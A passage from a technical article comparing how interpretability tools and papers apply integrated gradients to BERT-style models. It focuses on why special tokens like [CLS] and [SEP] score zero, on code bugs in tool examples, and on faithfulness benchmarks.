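The package's explainer for text pairs also departs from this reasoning. Version 0.8.1 introduced it for models such as cross-encoders, which read two texts together and score how well they match. These models also need to tell the two texts apart. In the README's example, the query is "How many people live in Berlin?" and the word "berlin" gets 0.37 in the query and 0.18 in the passage. Both [SEP] tokens score 0.0, as they would on a word-only path. So the package seems to use word-only scores for this task and combined scores for another task with paired texts,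 and the README has no warning against comparing them.

These inconsistencies are unlikely to be fixed. Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to the package's repository to August 30, 2023, although the README describes the package as "still in active development". An early 2026 copy of the Ecosyste.ms page, *transformers-interpret*, still dates the last change to more than two years earlier and lists 42 open issues.

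### Alibi's example after normalisation

Alibi is a library of explanation methods from the company Seldon. The introduction to Seldon's *Integrated gradients for transformers models* defines IG for text with gradients "with respect to the word embedding layer", but the code selects `auto_model.layers[0].layers[0].embeddings`, the whole embedding module of DistilBERT, or of BERT if the user picks that model.

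Alibi interpolates the normalised sum of the embeddings, which may divide the total attribution among the tokens differently than the word-only path does. The difference would not matter if the module ended with the raw sum, because the example changes only the word ids, so the input and baseline have the same position and segment embeddings.

Alibi's baseline keeps every token that the tokenizer counts as special and replaces the others with [PAD]. Seldon points out that this forces the special tokens' scores to zero. The code also keeps [UNK], which the example uses for any word in its film reviews that isn't among the data set's 10,000 words. One review contains "his performance was quite [UNK]", where the missing word was presumably the reviewer's verdict. DistilBERT can't recover that word, but the presence of an unknown word after "quite" may still affect its prediction. The baseline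 gives [UNK] a score of zero even if it does. Replacing [UNK] with [PAD] as well would let IG measure the effect.

The user can select another layer, and the code includes a commented-out line for the first transformer layer. Seldon cautions that hidden layers already mix information from different tokens, and that the zeros for special tokens apply to the embedding layer.

The switch from DistilBERT to BERT probably doesn't work as printed. BERT's tokenizer normally returns segment ids along with the word ids and attention mask, and the example passes everything except the word ids to the model as extra arguments. However, the example's wrapper around the model accepts an attention mask but no segment ids. To explain BERT, a user would have to add a segment id argument to the wrapper and pass it to the model.

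### TextAttack's row of padding

TextAttack is a library for finding small changes to a text that change a model's prediction. Its tutorial *Explain Attacking BERT models using CAptum* applies LIG to a BERT-base model that sorts news stories by topic. Like Alibi's example, it hooks the whole embedding module and varies only the word ids, so the position and segment ids are the same for the input and the baseline. Its simpler baseline sets every word id to 0, which is [PAD] in this model's vocabulary. This replaces [CLS] and [SEP] too, so they can have nonzero scores.

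The notebook has a mistake in the call to the model. Hugging Face's BERT classifier takes the attention mask as its second argument and the segment ids as its third. The notebook's function passes them in the opposite order:

```python
def calculate(input_ids, token_type_ids, attention_mask):
    return clone.model(input_ids, token_type_ids, attention_mask)[0]
```

Both arguments are grids of zeros and ones with the same shape, so the program runs without an error. The real tokens have a 1 in the attention mask, which BERT now treats as segment 1. The segment ids of a single text are all 0, which BERT now uses as a mask that hides every token. The Transformers versions of that time hid a token by lowering its attention scores by a large constant. Lowering all the scores equally doesn't change the softmax output, so BERT attends to every token, including the padding after the shorter of the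 notebook's two news stories.

The baseline run has the same wrong segment ids, so these ids add nothing to the scores directly. But the scores are for the model's output when the story is in segment 1 and the padding is visible, which may differ from its normal output. Passing the two arguments by name would fix this.

The notebook also uses only 10 steps, compared with Captum's default of 50. It computes the convergence delta but never prints it, so a reader can't tell whether 10 steps were enough. It doesn't print the attributions either, and the attack that follows uses its own measure of word importance instead.

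### Inseq and models that generate text

Inseq explains the output of models that generate text. Its source code has classes for two kinds of model, those that predict the next word and those that turn one text into another, such as translation systems. A fine-tuned BERT classifier is neither, so Inseq doesn't support the models discussed so far. Its design is still a useful comparison because Inseq starts from the same Hugging Face method as transformers-interpret.

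Inseq looks up vectors in the table that `get_input_embeddings()` returns, so it attributes to word vectors. Some models multiply their word vectors by a constant before adding position vectors. For these models, Inseq multiplies the vectors it looks up by the same constant.

Inseq's baseline consists of the unknown token, or of padding if the tokenizer has no unknown token. By default, it keeps the token that marks the end of a text. Setting `include_eos_baseline` to true replaces this end marker with an unknown token. The option's name is easy to misread, but the documentation explains more clearly that it includes the end marker among the tokens that get an attribution.

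The code protects only this marker in the source text. If a tokenizer also adds a start marker with a different id, the baseline replaces that marker with the unknown token, so its score can be nonzero. In the text that a translation model generates, however, Inseq adds the start marker to both the input and the baseline, so the marker's word vector is the same in both.

### The choices side by side

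The table gives the default path in each tool. The entries for question answering in transformers-interpret are inferences from its printed scores.

| Tool | What moves | Position and segment vectors | Special tokens in the baseline | Version or date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| transformers-interpret, classification | Word vectors | Fixed; position scores available for some models | [CLS] and [SEP] kept | 0.10.0; no changes since August 2023 |
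| transformers-interpret, question answering | Probably the raw or normalised sum | Probably start from zero ids | [CLS] and [SEP] probably kept | 0.10.0; no changes since August 2023 |
| Alibi's example | Normalised sum | Same in input and baseline | All kept, including [UNK] | Undated, for TensorFlow |
| TextAttack's notebook | Normalised sum | Same in input and baseline | None kept | Captum 0.4.0 |
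| Inseq (no BERT classifiers) | Word vectors | No scores | End marker kept | Undated |
| Dibia's tutorial | One-hot word vectors (gradients, no path) | Fixed | No baseline | For TensorFlow 2.0 |

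## Why do [CLS] and [SEP] score zero in some outputs and not in others?

The tools compared above keep different special tokens in their baselines, which explains most of the zeros their users see. A token always scores zero if its vector is the same in the input and the baseline, however much the model relies on it.

This follows from the last step of IG. Let *v* be a token's vector at the module the user chose, *v′* its counterpart in the baseline and *D* the average gradient along the path. The token's score is

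$$A_t = \sum_{d=1}^{768} (v_{t,d} - v'_{t,d})\,D_{t,d} .$$

If a token's input and baseline vectors are equal, all 768 terms in its score are zero, whatever the gradient. With `multiply_by_inputs` turned off, Captum doesn't multiply by the difference between the vectors, so [CLS] normally gets a nonzero score even if the baseline keeps it.

A token whose score isn't forced to zero may still score close to zero, because its positive and negative attributions can cancel when summed. To tell the two cases apart, a user can compute the norm of the token's attribution vector, which is zero only if all 768 attributions are zero.

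An exact zero can also come from the gradient. If the attention mask hides a [PAD] token, the other tokens' attention weights on it are zero, so its vector cannot affect a classifier that reads only [CLS]. Its score is then zero even if its vector changes along the path. Unlike a forced zero, this zero reflects how the model processes the input.

### The rule case by case

The table applies the rule to a sentence pair with the first [SEP] in segment 0 and the last in segment 1. "Free" means the token can have a nonzero score. The baselines that keep special tokens or use [PAD] everywhere have the same position and segment ids as the input. The zero-vector baseline puts zeros in place of whatever vectors the path interpolates. The zero-id baseline keeps the words [CLS] and [SEP] but sets all position and segment ids to 0.

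| Path | Baseline | [CLS] | First [SEP] | Last [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors only | Keeps special tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Word vectors only | [PAD] everywhere | Free | Free | Free |
| Word vectors only | Zero vectors | Free | Free | Free |
| Word vectors only | Zero ids | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised sum | Keeps special tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Normalised sum | [PAD] everywhere | Free | Free | Free |
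| Normalised sum | Zero vectors | Free | Free | Free |
| Normalised sum | Zero ids | 0 | Free | Free |
| Three tables | Keeps special tokens | 0 in all three | 0 in all three | 0 in all three |
| Three tables | [PAD] everywhere | Word free, others 0 | Word free, others 0 | Word free, others 0 |
| Three tables | Zero vectors | Free in all three | Free in all three | Free in all three |
| Three tables | Zero ids | 0 in all three | Position free, others 0 | Position and segment free, word 0 |

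When the baseline sets all position and segment ids to zero, [CLS] doesn't change, because it is already at position 0 in segment 0. In a text pair, both [SEP] tokens move to position 0, and the second also moves from segment 1 to segment 0. A single text has only one [SEP], which is already in segment 0, so only its position changes.

Starting all three embedding tables from zero vectors causes the numerical failure described earlier, so each token's three scores add up to almost zero even though nothing forces that sum to be zero.

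### Exact zeros in transformers-interpret

The transformers-interpret README on PyPI shows 0.0 for every special token in its classification and sentence-pair examples because the baseline keeps these tokens.

The package's explainer for named entities shows how misleading these zeros can be. It explains models that label every token, for example as "person" or "place", and computes a separate explanation for each token's label. The release notes on Ecosyste.ms print all of these explanations for "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple." Five of the seven ordinary tokens have the highest score for their own label, between 0.75 and 0.96, but [CLS] and [SEP] each score 0.0 for theirs. The model computes a token's label from the last layer's vector for that token, so it would be odd if the token's own input vector mattered for "Apple" and the full stop but not for [SEP].

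In the README's example about Paris and Emmanuel Macron, the model wrongly labels [SEP] as the start of a place name. The explanation gives "paris" 0.55, "emmanuel" 0.48 and [SEP] 0.0. The model may make this mistake because it learned nothing useful about labelling [SEP], but the explanation can't show that. The baseline also contains [SEP], so IG attributes the whole change in the output to the words.

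An exact zero on an ordinary word suggests a fault. In the README's example, a BART model scores a sentence about a new Macbook for three topics: finance, technology and sports. The opening marker gets 0.0 for each topic, as expected, but so does the first word, "Today". A computed score is unlikely to be exactly zero all three times. Either the baseline keeps "Today" by mistake, or the list of scores is misaligned with the list of tokens, so some scores belong to neighbouring tokens. The example is also hard to trust because the largest finance score in magnitude, by far, is −0.89 for "the".

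The opposite happens in an example that scores a film comment for seven emotions. In the README's output, the token just before the closing marker prints as an empty string. The closing marker always gets 0.0, but the empty token gets −0.47 for surprise and −0.34 for sadness, the second-largest score by magnitude in both cases. The empty token evidently differs from its counterpart in the baseline. A token that stands for no visible word can therefore receive a lot of attribution if the baseline replaces it.

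### Do zero ids explain the question-answering scores?

The README's question-answering example has 40 tokens, with [SEP] at positions 7 and 39. It prints these scores:

| Explanation | [CLS] | First [SEP] | Last [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 0.0 | −0.096 | −0.089 |
| End of the answer | 0.0 | −0.116 | −0.092 |

The 0.0 for [CLS] suggests a zero-id baseline. If that baseline keeps the words [CLS] and [SEP], both [SEP] tokens should have nonzero scores. A baseline made up entirely of [PAD] tokens fits less well, because [CLS] would then differ from its baseline and would be unlikely to score exactly zero for both the start and the end.

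The package's function quoted in the XLM-RoBERTa thread on GitHub supports this explanation, because it sets all the baseline's segment ids to 0. This alone would not allow the first [SEP] a nonzero score, because its correct segment id is also 0. The score could be nonzero if the package wrongly put the first [SEP] in segment 1, as it seems to do with the last token of a single text. The printed scores could therefore come from segment ids alone, with positions fixed.

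The position scores for "This was a really good film I enjoyed it a lot" make this alternative less likely. In the release notes on Ecosyste.ms, the opening marker has a position score of 0.0 and the closing marker has 0.08. A baseline that puts every token at position 0 would produce this pattern. A random permutation of the 13 tokens would leave the opening marker in place only one time in 13. That version of the package gave RoBERTa the wrong position ids, but the opening marker's zero depends only on the first id being 0 in both the input and the baseline.

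In the same example, the closing marker has a word score of 0.0 because the baseline keeps the word, but a position score of 0.08 because the baseline moves the marker.

These position scores come from the classification explainer, so the zero-id explanation for question answering is still an inference. If it is right, the −0.096 for the first [SEP] measures the effect of moving a separator from position 0 to position 7, and possibly of changing its segment, rightly or wrongly. It doesn't measure whether the model needs a separator, because the word vector of [SEP] stays the same along the whole path.

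### What happens without a baseline

If the user gives no baseline, Captum uses 0 for every input. For word ids, this selects the token with id 0 in the model's vocabulary, which for BERT is [PAD]. An example in Hugging Face's *Glossary* shows a short sentence that begins with 101 for [CLS], ends with 102 for [SEP] and is padded with zeros. Captum's default baseline for BERT is therefore a row of [PAD] tokens. [CLS] and [SEP] differ from this baseline, so they can receive nonzero scores.

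RoBERTa numbers its special tokens differently from BERT. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists the ids for I-BERT, an integer-only version of RoBERTa, as 0 for the start marker, 1 for padding and 2 for the end marker. In models with this vocabulary, Captum's default baseline is a row of start markers, so on a word-only path the real start marker always scores zero, while the end marker can have a nonzero score. A user who runs the same code on BERT and RoBERTa could easily conclude that only BERT uses its start marker.

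The forum post *Why do captum's perturbation and IG treat input & target differently?* uses Captum's default baseline. The user has a BERT model that chooses among five legal holdings for a court case. Each of the five inputs contains the case, then the first [SEP], then a candidate holding. The user hooks the whole embedding module, and Captum sets the baseline's word and segment ids to zero. BERT numbers the positions itself, so they are the same in the input and the baseline.

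In this call, [CLS] and the first [SEP] change into [PAD] but keep their position and segment. The last [SEP] changes into [PAD] and also moves from segment 1 to segment 0. All three tokens can have nonzero scores, but the last [SEP]'s score combines the effects of the token change and the segment change. The words of the candidate holding have the same problem, but the words of the case do not, because they stay in the same segment. Passing the segment ids as an additional argument would remove this difference.

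Building the baseline from the tokenizer's own ids is safer. The code in another forum post, *LayerIntegratedGradients throwing error when using BART*, puts the start marker first, the end marker last and the padding token everywhere in between. It reads each id from the tokenizer, so it also works for vocabularies with different numbering. But it suits only single texts. In a BERT sentence pair, it would replace the middle [SEP] with [PAD], so that [SEP] could get a nonzero score while the final [SEP] would still be forced to zero.

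Captum's `TextTokenInput`, a class for methods that remove tokens from a text, also has a default baseline of 0. Users can list [CLS] and [SEP] in its separate `skip_tokens` setting, which keeps them in the text but doesn't treat them as features, so they get no score. Omitting the score is clearer than printing 0.0, which looks like a measurement.

### What a nonzero score for [CLS] or [SEP] would mean

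[CLS] can score zero even though the classifier uses the last layer's vector at [CLS], which contains information from the whole text. IG at the embedding module instead scores the vector that enters the first layer. In BERT, this vector is the same for every text because [CLS] always has the same word, position and segment.

If the user hooks the last layer instead and the classifier reads only [CLS], the gradient there is zero for every other token. By completeness, [CLS] then gets 100% of the attribution, although it can get 0% at the input end of the network with the same model, text and baseline.

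With [PAD] as the baseline word and fixed positions, the score of [CLS] on a word-only path is

$$A_{\text{[CLS]}} = (w_{\text{[CLS]}} - w_{\text{[PAD]}}) \cdot D_{\text{[CLS]}} .$$

The displacement is the same for every text, so only the gradient can make the score vary between texts. If [CLS] only added a constant to the output, its score would be the same for every text, so a varying score means that its effect depends on the other tokens. A high score for [CLS] is then a reason to look at how the model uses the token together with the text, since the token itself contains no information about the text.

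[SEP] has the same displacement at both of its places in a sentence pair, so its two word scores also differ only because of the gradients. Its position score can reflect the length of the text, because the first [SEP] marks the end of the first text and the last one marks the end of the whole input.

[SEP] can have a high attention weight without having a high attribution. Attention multiplies each token's weight by a value vector computed from that token, so a high weight on a short value vector adds little. But the weights sum to 1, so attention to [SEP] leaves less for the words. When the baseline replaces [SEP] with [PAD], both the value vector and the distribution of the weights may change, and the score for [SEP] combines the two effects.

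### The case for keeping special tokens in the baseline

Most published set-ups keep [CLS] and [SEP] in the baseline. Zaman and Belinkov (2022) do this in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, which studies models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their IG baseline uses [PAD] for every token except [CLS] and [SEP]. They cite a 2021 tutorial by Sajjad and colleagues for this choice. Kokhlikyan, one of that tutorial's presenters, is also the first author of the Captum paper, and Captum's BERT tutorial uses the same baseline tokens.

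Keeping [CLS] and [SEP] in the baseline suits a study that compares the scores of English words with those of the matching words in translations. Because the two tokens are the same in the input and the baseline, their scores must be zero, and the words share the whole change in the output.

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) keeps [CLS], [SEP] and [PAD] so that their scores remain zero. It uses IG to find words that signal psychological traits such as agency (the capacity to set and pursue goals), and [SEP] would not be useful in a list of such words.

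The paper's other reason for its baseline is less convincing: the model's output on the baseline should be close to zero, so that the scores add up to the output on the real text. Keeping [CLS] and [SEP] in the baseline gives them zero scores but doesn't ensure an output near zero, because the model can give any output for a text of filler tokens. Aiming for zero makes sense for a model that outputs one number for agency, if 0 means neutral. A classifier with two labels can't give both a probability near zero, because the two probabilities add up to 1.

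A stronger argument for keeping [CLS] and [SEP] in the baseline is that BERT's input always includes them in ordinary use. A baseline that keeps them represents a text with the usual format and no words, although its row of [PAD] or [MASK] tokens is still unusual. Replacing the markers as well moves the baseline even further from the training data, and the scores then account for the difference between a formatted text and no text at all.

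### The case for letting them vary

A model may depend on special tokens. For example, a sentence-pair model might need [SEP] to tell the two sentences apart, or a classifier might have learned to use the position of [SEP] as a sign of length. Attributions can't show this dependence if the baseline keeps these tokens, and readers who don't know that this sets their scores to 0.0 may conclude that the tokens don't matter.

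Keeping [SEP] in the baseline also changes the scores of words. In the earlier example, F(h) = h₁h₂, the word scored 6 when the other input stayed fixed and 3 when both started at zero. If the other input is [SEP], keeping it fixed gives the word full credit for an effect that depends on both inputs.

Special tokens can also skew comparisons between methods. Besides IG, Zaman and Belinkov test a method that multiplies each vector by its gradient and has no baseline. That method can give [CLS] and [SEP] nonzero scores, while their version of IG can't. Suppose a test removes the top 20% of tokens in a 15-token pair, including special tokens. A method that ranks [CLS] and both [SEP] tokens highest would remove no words. A fair test should either exclude special tokens for every method or allow every method to score them.

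Other methods can force zeros too. SHAP is a library that estimates each token's contribution by hiding different parts of the text. In its documentation, the code in *Explaining a Question Answering Transformers Model* splits every partly hidden text at [SEP] to recover the question and the passage. This would fail if SHAP hid [SEP], so SHAP must keep it, and [SEP] scores 0.0 for the same reason as in IG.

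Keeping the special tokens in the baseline seems better for explaining an output in terms of words. IG then attributes the whole change in the output to the parts of the text that differ from other texts. The user can test the effect of [SEP] separately by running the model on the real text once with [SEP] and once with [PAD] in its place. The difference between those two outputs is easier to interpret than an IG score for which the words and the separator change at the same time.

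### How much attribution goes to special tokens?

The evidence is limited to individual examples. Where the baseline forces [CLS] and [SEP] to score zero, their share of the attribution is 0% in every example, so averaging over a large data set would not change it.

In the question-answering example on PyPI, the two [SEP] tokens account for about 7% of the sum of absolute scores for the start of the answer and 6% for the end. An even split among the 40 tokens would give them 5%. In the position-score example with the film review, the closing marker accounts for about 5%, less than the roughly 8% it would get from an even split among 13 tokens. In the emotion example, the empty token, which isn't one of the usual markers, gets about 15% of the total for surprise.

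These shares measure different things. The question-answering scores probably come from changes in position and segment, while the emotion scores come from replacing a token. None of them shows how much attribution [CLS] and [SEP] would get if the baseline replaced their word vectors.

Captum's tutorial includes both [SEP] tokens in its segment ranking for the end of the answer, but it doesn't help explain the zeros because it doesn't print the segment scores.

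### Dropping and rescaling the scores

Users often remove special tokens before showing an explanation. Suppose a zero-id baseline gives these scores for "good film", which add up to a change of 0.26 in the output:

| Treatment | [CLS] | good | film | [SEP] | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0 | 0.32 | 0.24 | −0.30 | 0.26 |
| Drop [CLS] and [SEP] | – | 0.32 | 0.24 | – | 0.56 |
| Divide all scores by the length of their vector, 0.5 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.48 | −0.60 | 0.52 |
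| Drop [CLS] and [SEP], then divide by the new length, 0.4 | – | 0.80 | 0.60 | – | 1.40 |

Dropping [CLS] has no effect because its score is zero. Dropping [SEP] breaks completeness, because the scores of the two words add up to more than twice the actual change. Dividing the scores by the length of their vector also changes their sum. "Good" still has four thirds of the score of "film", so scores can be compared within a text but not between texts. If another text had the same original scores for its words but a forced zero for [SEP], "good" would get 0.80 after rescaling instead of 0.64.

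In the README's question-answering example, dropping both [SEP] tokens would raise the sum of the scores by about 11% for the start of the answer and 12% for the end. For the start, rescaling afterwards would increase the size of each remaining score by less than 1%, because the squares of the two [SEP] scores are small. A user could hardly see the difference in a heat map, but the scores would no longer match the change in the output.

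Argilla's tutorial *Analyzing predictions with model explainability methods* takes scores from the classification explainer in transformers-interpret and drops the first and last, which belong to [CLS] and [SEP]. Both scores are always zero because the baseline keeps those tokens, so dropping them changes neither the sum nor the norm of the score vector. If the baseline replaced the tokens, dropping their scores would remove part of the attribution.

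The tutorial keeps all the SHAP scores, but rescales them within each text so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1. This changes scores of zero unless the lowest and highest scores are equally far from zero. For example, scores of −0.1, 0 and 0.3 become −1, −0.5 and 1. Argilla shows negative scores in red, as evidence against the predicted label, so the token that scored zero would appear to count against the prediction. Dividing all the scores by the largest absolute value would also fit them between −1 and 1, without changing the zeros.

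## Does the choice make explanations more faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, and plausible if it matches what a person would expect. No published study seems to have run IG along both a word-only path and a path through the summed embeddings on the same encoder and measured how faithful each set of scores is. The closest evidence is the report mentioned earlier, from Lightrun's copy of a Captum thread, that the choice changed some words' scores. The report doesn't indicate which scores are better.

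Published work tends to pick a module without testing the alternatives. *LRG at SemEval-2021 Task 4* (2021) uses Captum with 25 steps to attribute to the "embedding outputs" of a BERT model that predicts a missing word. When the right word was "legislative", words like "senate", "senators" and "municipal" had high scores. These words are plausible, but another path might have produced an equally plausible list.

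The rest of the evidence is indirect because it comes from studies that change the baseline or the shape of the path, but not the embeddings.

### The baseline matters more than the shape of the path

Most of these studies use two measures. Let *r* be the tokens with the highest scores, often the top 20%, and let *p* be the probability of the predicted class. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } r) , \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r \text{ alone}) .$$

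If the model assigns a review a 0.95 probability of being favourable, and this falls to 0.60 without the top tokens, comprehensiveness is 0.35. If the top tokens alone give 0.90, sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency indicate a more faithful explanation.

Sanyal and Ren used these measures to test Discretized IG (DIG), which bends the path towards real words. With [PAD] as the baseline, DIG beat plain IG in eight of nine combinations of encoder and data set, which suggested that plain IG's straight path was a serious problem. But when *Sequential Integrated Gradients* repeated the comparison with [MASK] as the baseline, plain IG beat DIG on nearly every measure.

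Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024) propose another bent path in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (UDIG). UDIG places points evenly along the straight line, then looks for a real word near each one. The table gives comprehensiveness for DistilBERT on three sets of film reviews. The [PAD] rows come from Sanyal and Ren, the UDIG row from Sinha Roy and Kundu, and the other [MASK] rows from *Sequential Integrated Gradients*.

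| Method | Baseline | SST2 | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | [PAD] | 0.248 | 0.182 | 0.208 |
| DIG | [PAD] | 0.310 | 0.319 | 0.257 |
| IG | [MASK] | 0.445 | 0.534 | 0.341 |
| DIG | [MASK] | 0.384 | 0.304 | 0.273 |
| UDIG | [MASK] | 0.389 | 0.365 | 0.273 |
| Sequential IG | [MASK] | 0.473 | 0.564 | 0.331 |

Comparing numbers across papers is risky, but results for gradient × input provide a check here. Both earlier papers tested this method, which multiplies each vector by its gradient and has no baseline. Its comprehensiveness was 0.112 in both papers on SST2, 0.081 and 0.077 on IMDB, and 0.068 in both on Rotten Tomatoes. The models and measures must therefore have been nearly the same, and the jump in IG's results comes from the baseline. On each data set, replacing [PAD] with [MASK] changed IG's comprehensiveness more than any change of path did.

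This also weakens the case for UDIG. Sinha Roy and Kundu report that it beats plain IG, but their IG figures for SST2 are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with [PAD], so the comparison changes both the baseline and the path. Plain IG with [MASK] scores higher than UDIG on all three data sets. UDIG has a median completeness error of 15% to 31%, depending on the model and data, while Sanyal and Ren aimed for an average of at most 5%.

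Sequential IG, which moves one word at a time, has the best results on two of the three data sets. It needs a separate run for every word, so a 25-word sentence takes about 25 times as long as a single run.

A fair comparison of word-only and summed paths would have to use the same baseline words for both. Otherwise, a change from [PAD] to [MASK] could easily hide the effect of the path.

### Four baselines on a RoBERTa model

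Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues came to a different conclusion about [MASK] in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*. They explained BERTAgent, a RoBERTa-based model that gives each text a single number for agency. Their baselines kept the special tokens and replaced all other tokens with zero vectors, [MASK], [PAD] or the mean of RoBERTa's input embeddings. They used four sets of texts:

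| Data set | Texts | Tokens per text |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets about Covid-19 | 1,600 | 25–64 |
| Sentences from IMDB reviews | 1,500 | 1–49 |
| Sentences from women's stories of verbal aggression | 1,335 | 5–40 |
| Very short tweets | 300 | 2–14 |

Because agency can be positive or negative, they ranked tokens by the absolute value of their scores and measured the absolute change in the output. They also computed an approximation error, which is the convergence delta as a share of the change that the attributions should add up to:

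$$\mathrm{AE} = \left| \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i - \big(F(x) - F(x')\big)}{F(x) - F(x')} \right| .$$

The baseline made little difference to comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which measure faithfulness. [MASK] was consistently the worst of the four baselines on both, by a statistically significant margin, and the other three were about equal. Although [MASK] had the least faithful scores, it had the lowest error in approximating the integral. Zero vectors came close, and [PAD] and the mean embedding had the highest errors.

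The number of steps mattered even less. Aghababaei and colleagues plotted errors for 50 to 1,000 steps. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency barely changed from 50 steps upwards, while the approximation error kept improving until about 300. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* reports a similar result for BERT on SST2, where going from 50 to 250 steps cut IG's average delta from 0.304 to 0.055 but raised comprehensiveness only from 0.345 to 0.352.

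Aghababaei and colleagues chose zero vectors and 300 steps. Zero vectors did well on the other measures and kept the model's output on the baseline closest to zero for most text lengths. With these settings, plain IG did about as well as Sequential IG. Sequential IG was better only on comprehensiveness for texts of up to ten tokens, and it took 4.66 seconds per short tweet, compared with 0.45 for plain IG. Two faster methods, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP, were worse on both measures.

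It is unclear why [MASK] did badly here and well on film reviews. RoBERTa itself is probably not the reason, because IG's comprehensiveness for a RoBERTa classifier on SST2 was 0.222 with [PAD] in Sanyal and Ren's tests and 0.405 with [MASK] in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*. Either of two other differences could matter, since BERTAgent predicts a number instead of a class and the ranking here is by absolute value.

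Three psychologists also judged whether the highlighted words in 178 texts expressed agency, and found false alarms in about 20% of them. Aghababaei and colleagues had already edited the IG scores behind these highlights by removing scores whose sign disagreed with the overall prediction and merging words that belong together grammatically. The ratings therefore measure how plausible the edited explanations are.

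All four baselines use the same kind of path, through what the paper calls the input embeddings of words. The results help a user choose a word baseline but don't show whether position vectors should change along the path.

### Is [MASK] a learned absence?

The argument for [MASK] is that a model can't interpret a missing word unless it has learned a representation for one. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* adds that the [PAD] vector is untrained and so might lie near a real word's vector, while [MASK] has replaced many different words in training. Sinha Roy and Kundu measured the model's output on sequences of each token. The outputs were similar for a single token, at 1.36 for [MASK] and 1.40 for [PAD], but for 100 tokens they were 0.07 and 1.12. However, an output near zero doesn't make the attributions faithful.

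*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the argument most fully. It holds that for an attribution to be faithful, the scores must predict the effect of changing the input, and the change must be of a kind that occurred in training. The paper's own model, Steerling-8B, learned to restore masked text. Training used a random masking rate between 0 and 1 for each block of text, so the inputs ranged from intact blocks to almost fully masked ones. A [MASK] baseline for IG is therefore a familiar input for this model.

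The argument is weaker for BERT, which was never trained on anything close to a fully masked text. Sequential IG fits BERT's training better because its baseline masks only one word. Even Steerling-8B was trained on whole tokens, never on a vector halfway between [MASK] and "good", so saying that the path runs through states the model was trained on overstates the case. Sanyal and Ren's objection to such blends still applies.

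For positions, the second condition favours a path that changes only the word embeddings, because BERT was not trained on zero position vectors or all-zero position ids. One could train an encoder that sometimes replaces a token's position vector with a learned "no position" vector, which would give position a baseline comparable to [MASK]. With ordinary BERT, holding position fixed avoids one unfamiliar change. That is a reason to expect better explanations, but the improvement would still need to be measured.

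### Planted shortcuts

Deleting words is not the only way to test an explanation. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted rules in the training data so that they knew which tokens a model used. They took three data sets, two of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and added synthetic examples equal to 20% of the original data. In these examples, special tokens determined the label in one of three ways:

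- **Single token:** one of two tokens gives away the label.
- **Token in context:** the same two tokens give away the label, but only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and their order determines the label.

BERT models trained on the mixed data correctly labeled at least 99.7% of a test set made up entirely of such examples. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, so nothing else in the texts could have revealed the label. Bastings and colleagues then checked how many of the planted tokens each explanation method ranked at the top.

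They tried eight settings of IG, combining a zero or [MASK] baseline, 100 or 1,000 steps, and attribution to probabilities or to logits, the scores from which the model computes probabilities. They also reported results for a [PAD] baseline. The table gives the precision for BERT with attribution to logits. The last column gives the precision from ranking tokens by the length of the gradient at the real input, without any path.

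| Data set and shortcut | IG, zero vectors | IG, [MASK] | IG, [PAD] | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, single token | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| SST2, token in context | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| SST2, ordered pair | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, single token | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.96 |
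| Toxicity, single token | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.99 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

[MASK] was usually the best baseline for IG, but IG still did much worse than the plain gradient. Attributing to probabilities usually made IG even worse. On the toxicity data with a single-token shortcut, precision with [MASK] fell from 0.69 to 0.28 or less.

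IG's poor results may come partly from how Bastings and colleagues combined each token's 768 attributions. They added them up, so positive and negative values could cancel, and none of their eight IG settings used the length of the attribution vector instead. The plain gradient's precision fell to between 0.34 and 0.46 when they averaged its components instead of taking its length. Zaman and Belinkov found a similar effect with IG when they measured how well a word's scores agreed across translations of a sentence. The correlation was 0.19 when they averaged each word's attributions and 0.61 when they took the length of the attribution vector.

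The nine results in the zero-vector column stay the same whether IG uses logits or probabilities and whether it takes 100 or 1,000 steps, and they equal those of gradient × input. Bastings and colleagues conclude that more steps make no difference with this baseline. The numerical failure described earlier, on a path from zero to the whole raw sum, could explain these matches. Every gradient on that path would be a multiple of the gradient at the real input, so IG would rank tokens exactly as gradient × input does. A word-only path would normally give a different ranking.

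If this is right, the zero-vector results illustrate how the choice of embeddings can ruin an explanation, and the token scores would be so close to zero that rounding errors could change their order. This is a guess, because the paper describes the interpolated vectors only as the embeddings of the input tokens. Each result also comes from a single training run.

### Why deletion cannot test a position score

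Suppose a classifier uses only positions to label a text "long" if it has more than 20 tokens. Masking words doesn't change its output, so comprehensiveness is zero for every ranking. Deleting any four tokens from a 22-token text flips the label. In both cases, an explanation that correctly credits position scores no better than a random one.

Deletion also changes more than the deleted word. Removing "film" from "the film was not good" moves the last three words one place to the left, so each gets a different position vector. If the output changes, "film" may have mattered, or the model may have reacted to the shift. In a sentence pair, deleting a word from the first sentence also moves the boundary between the sentences. Replacing words with [MASK] keeps the other words in place, but then the test doesn't change any positions.

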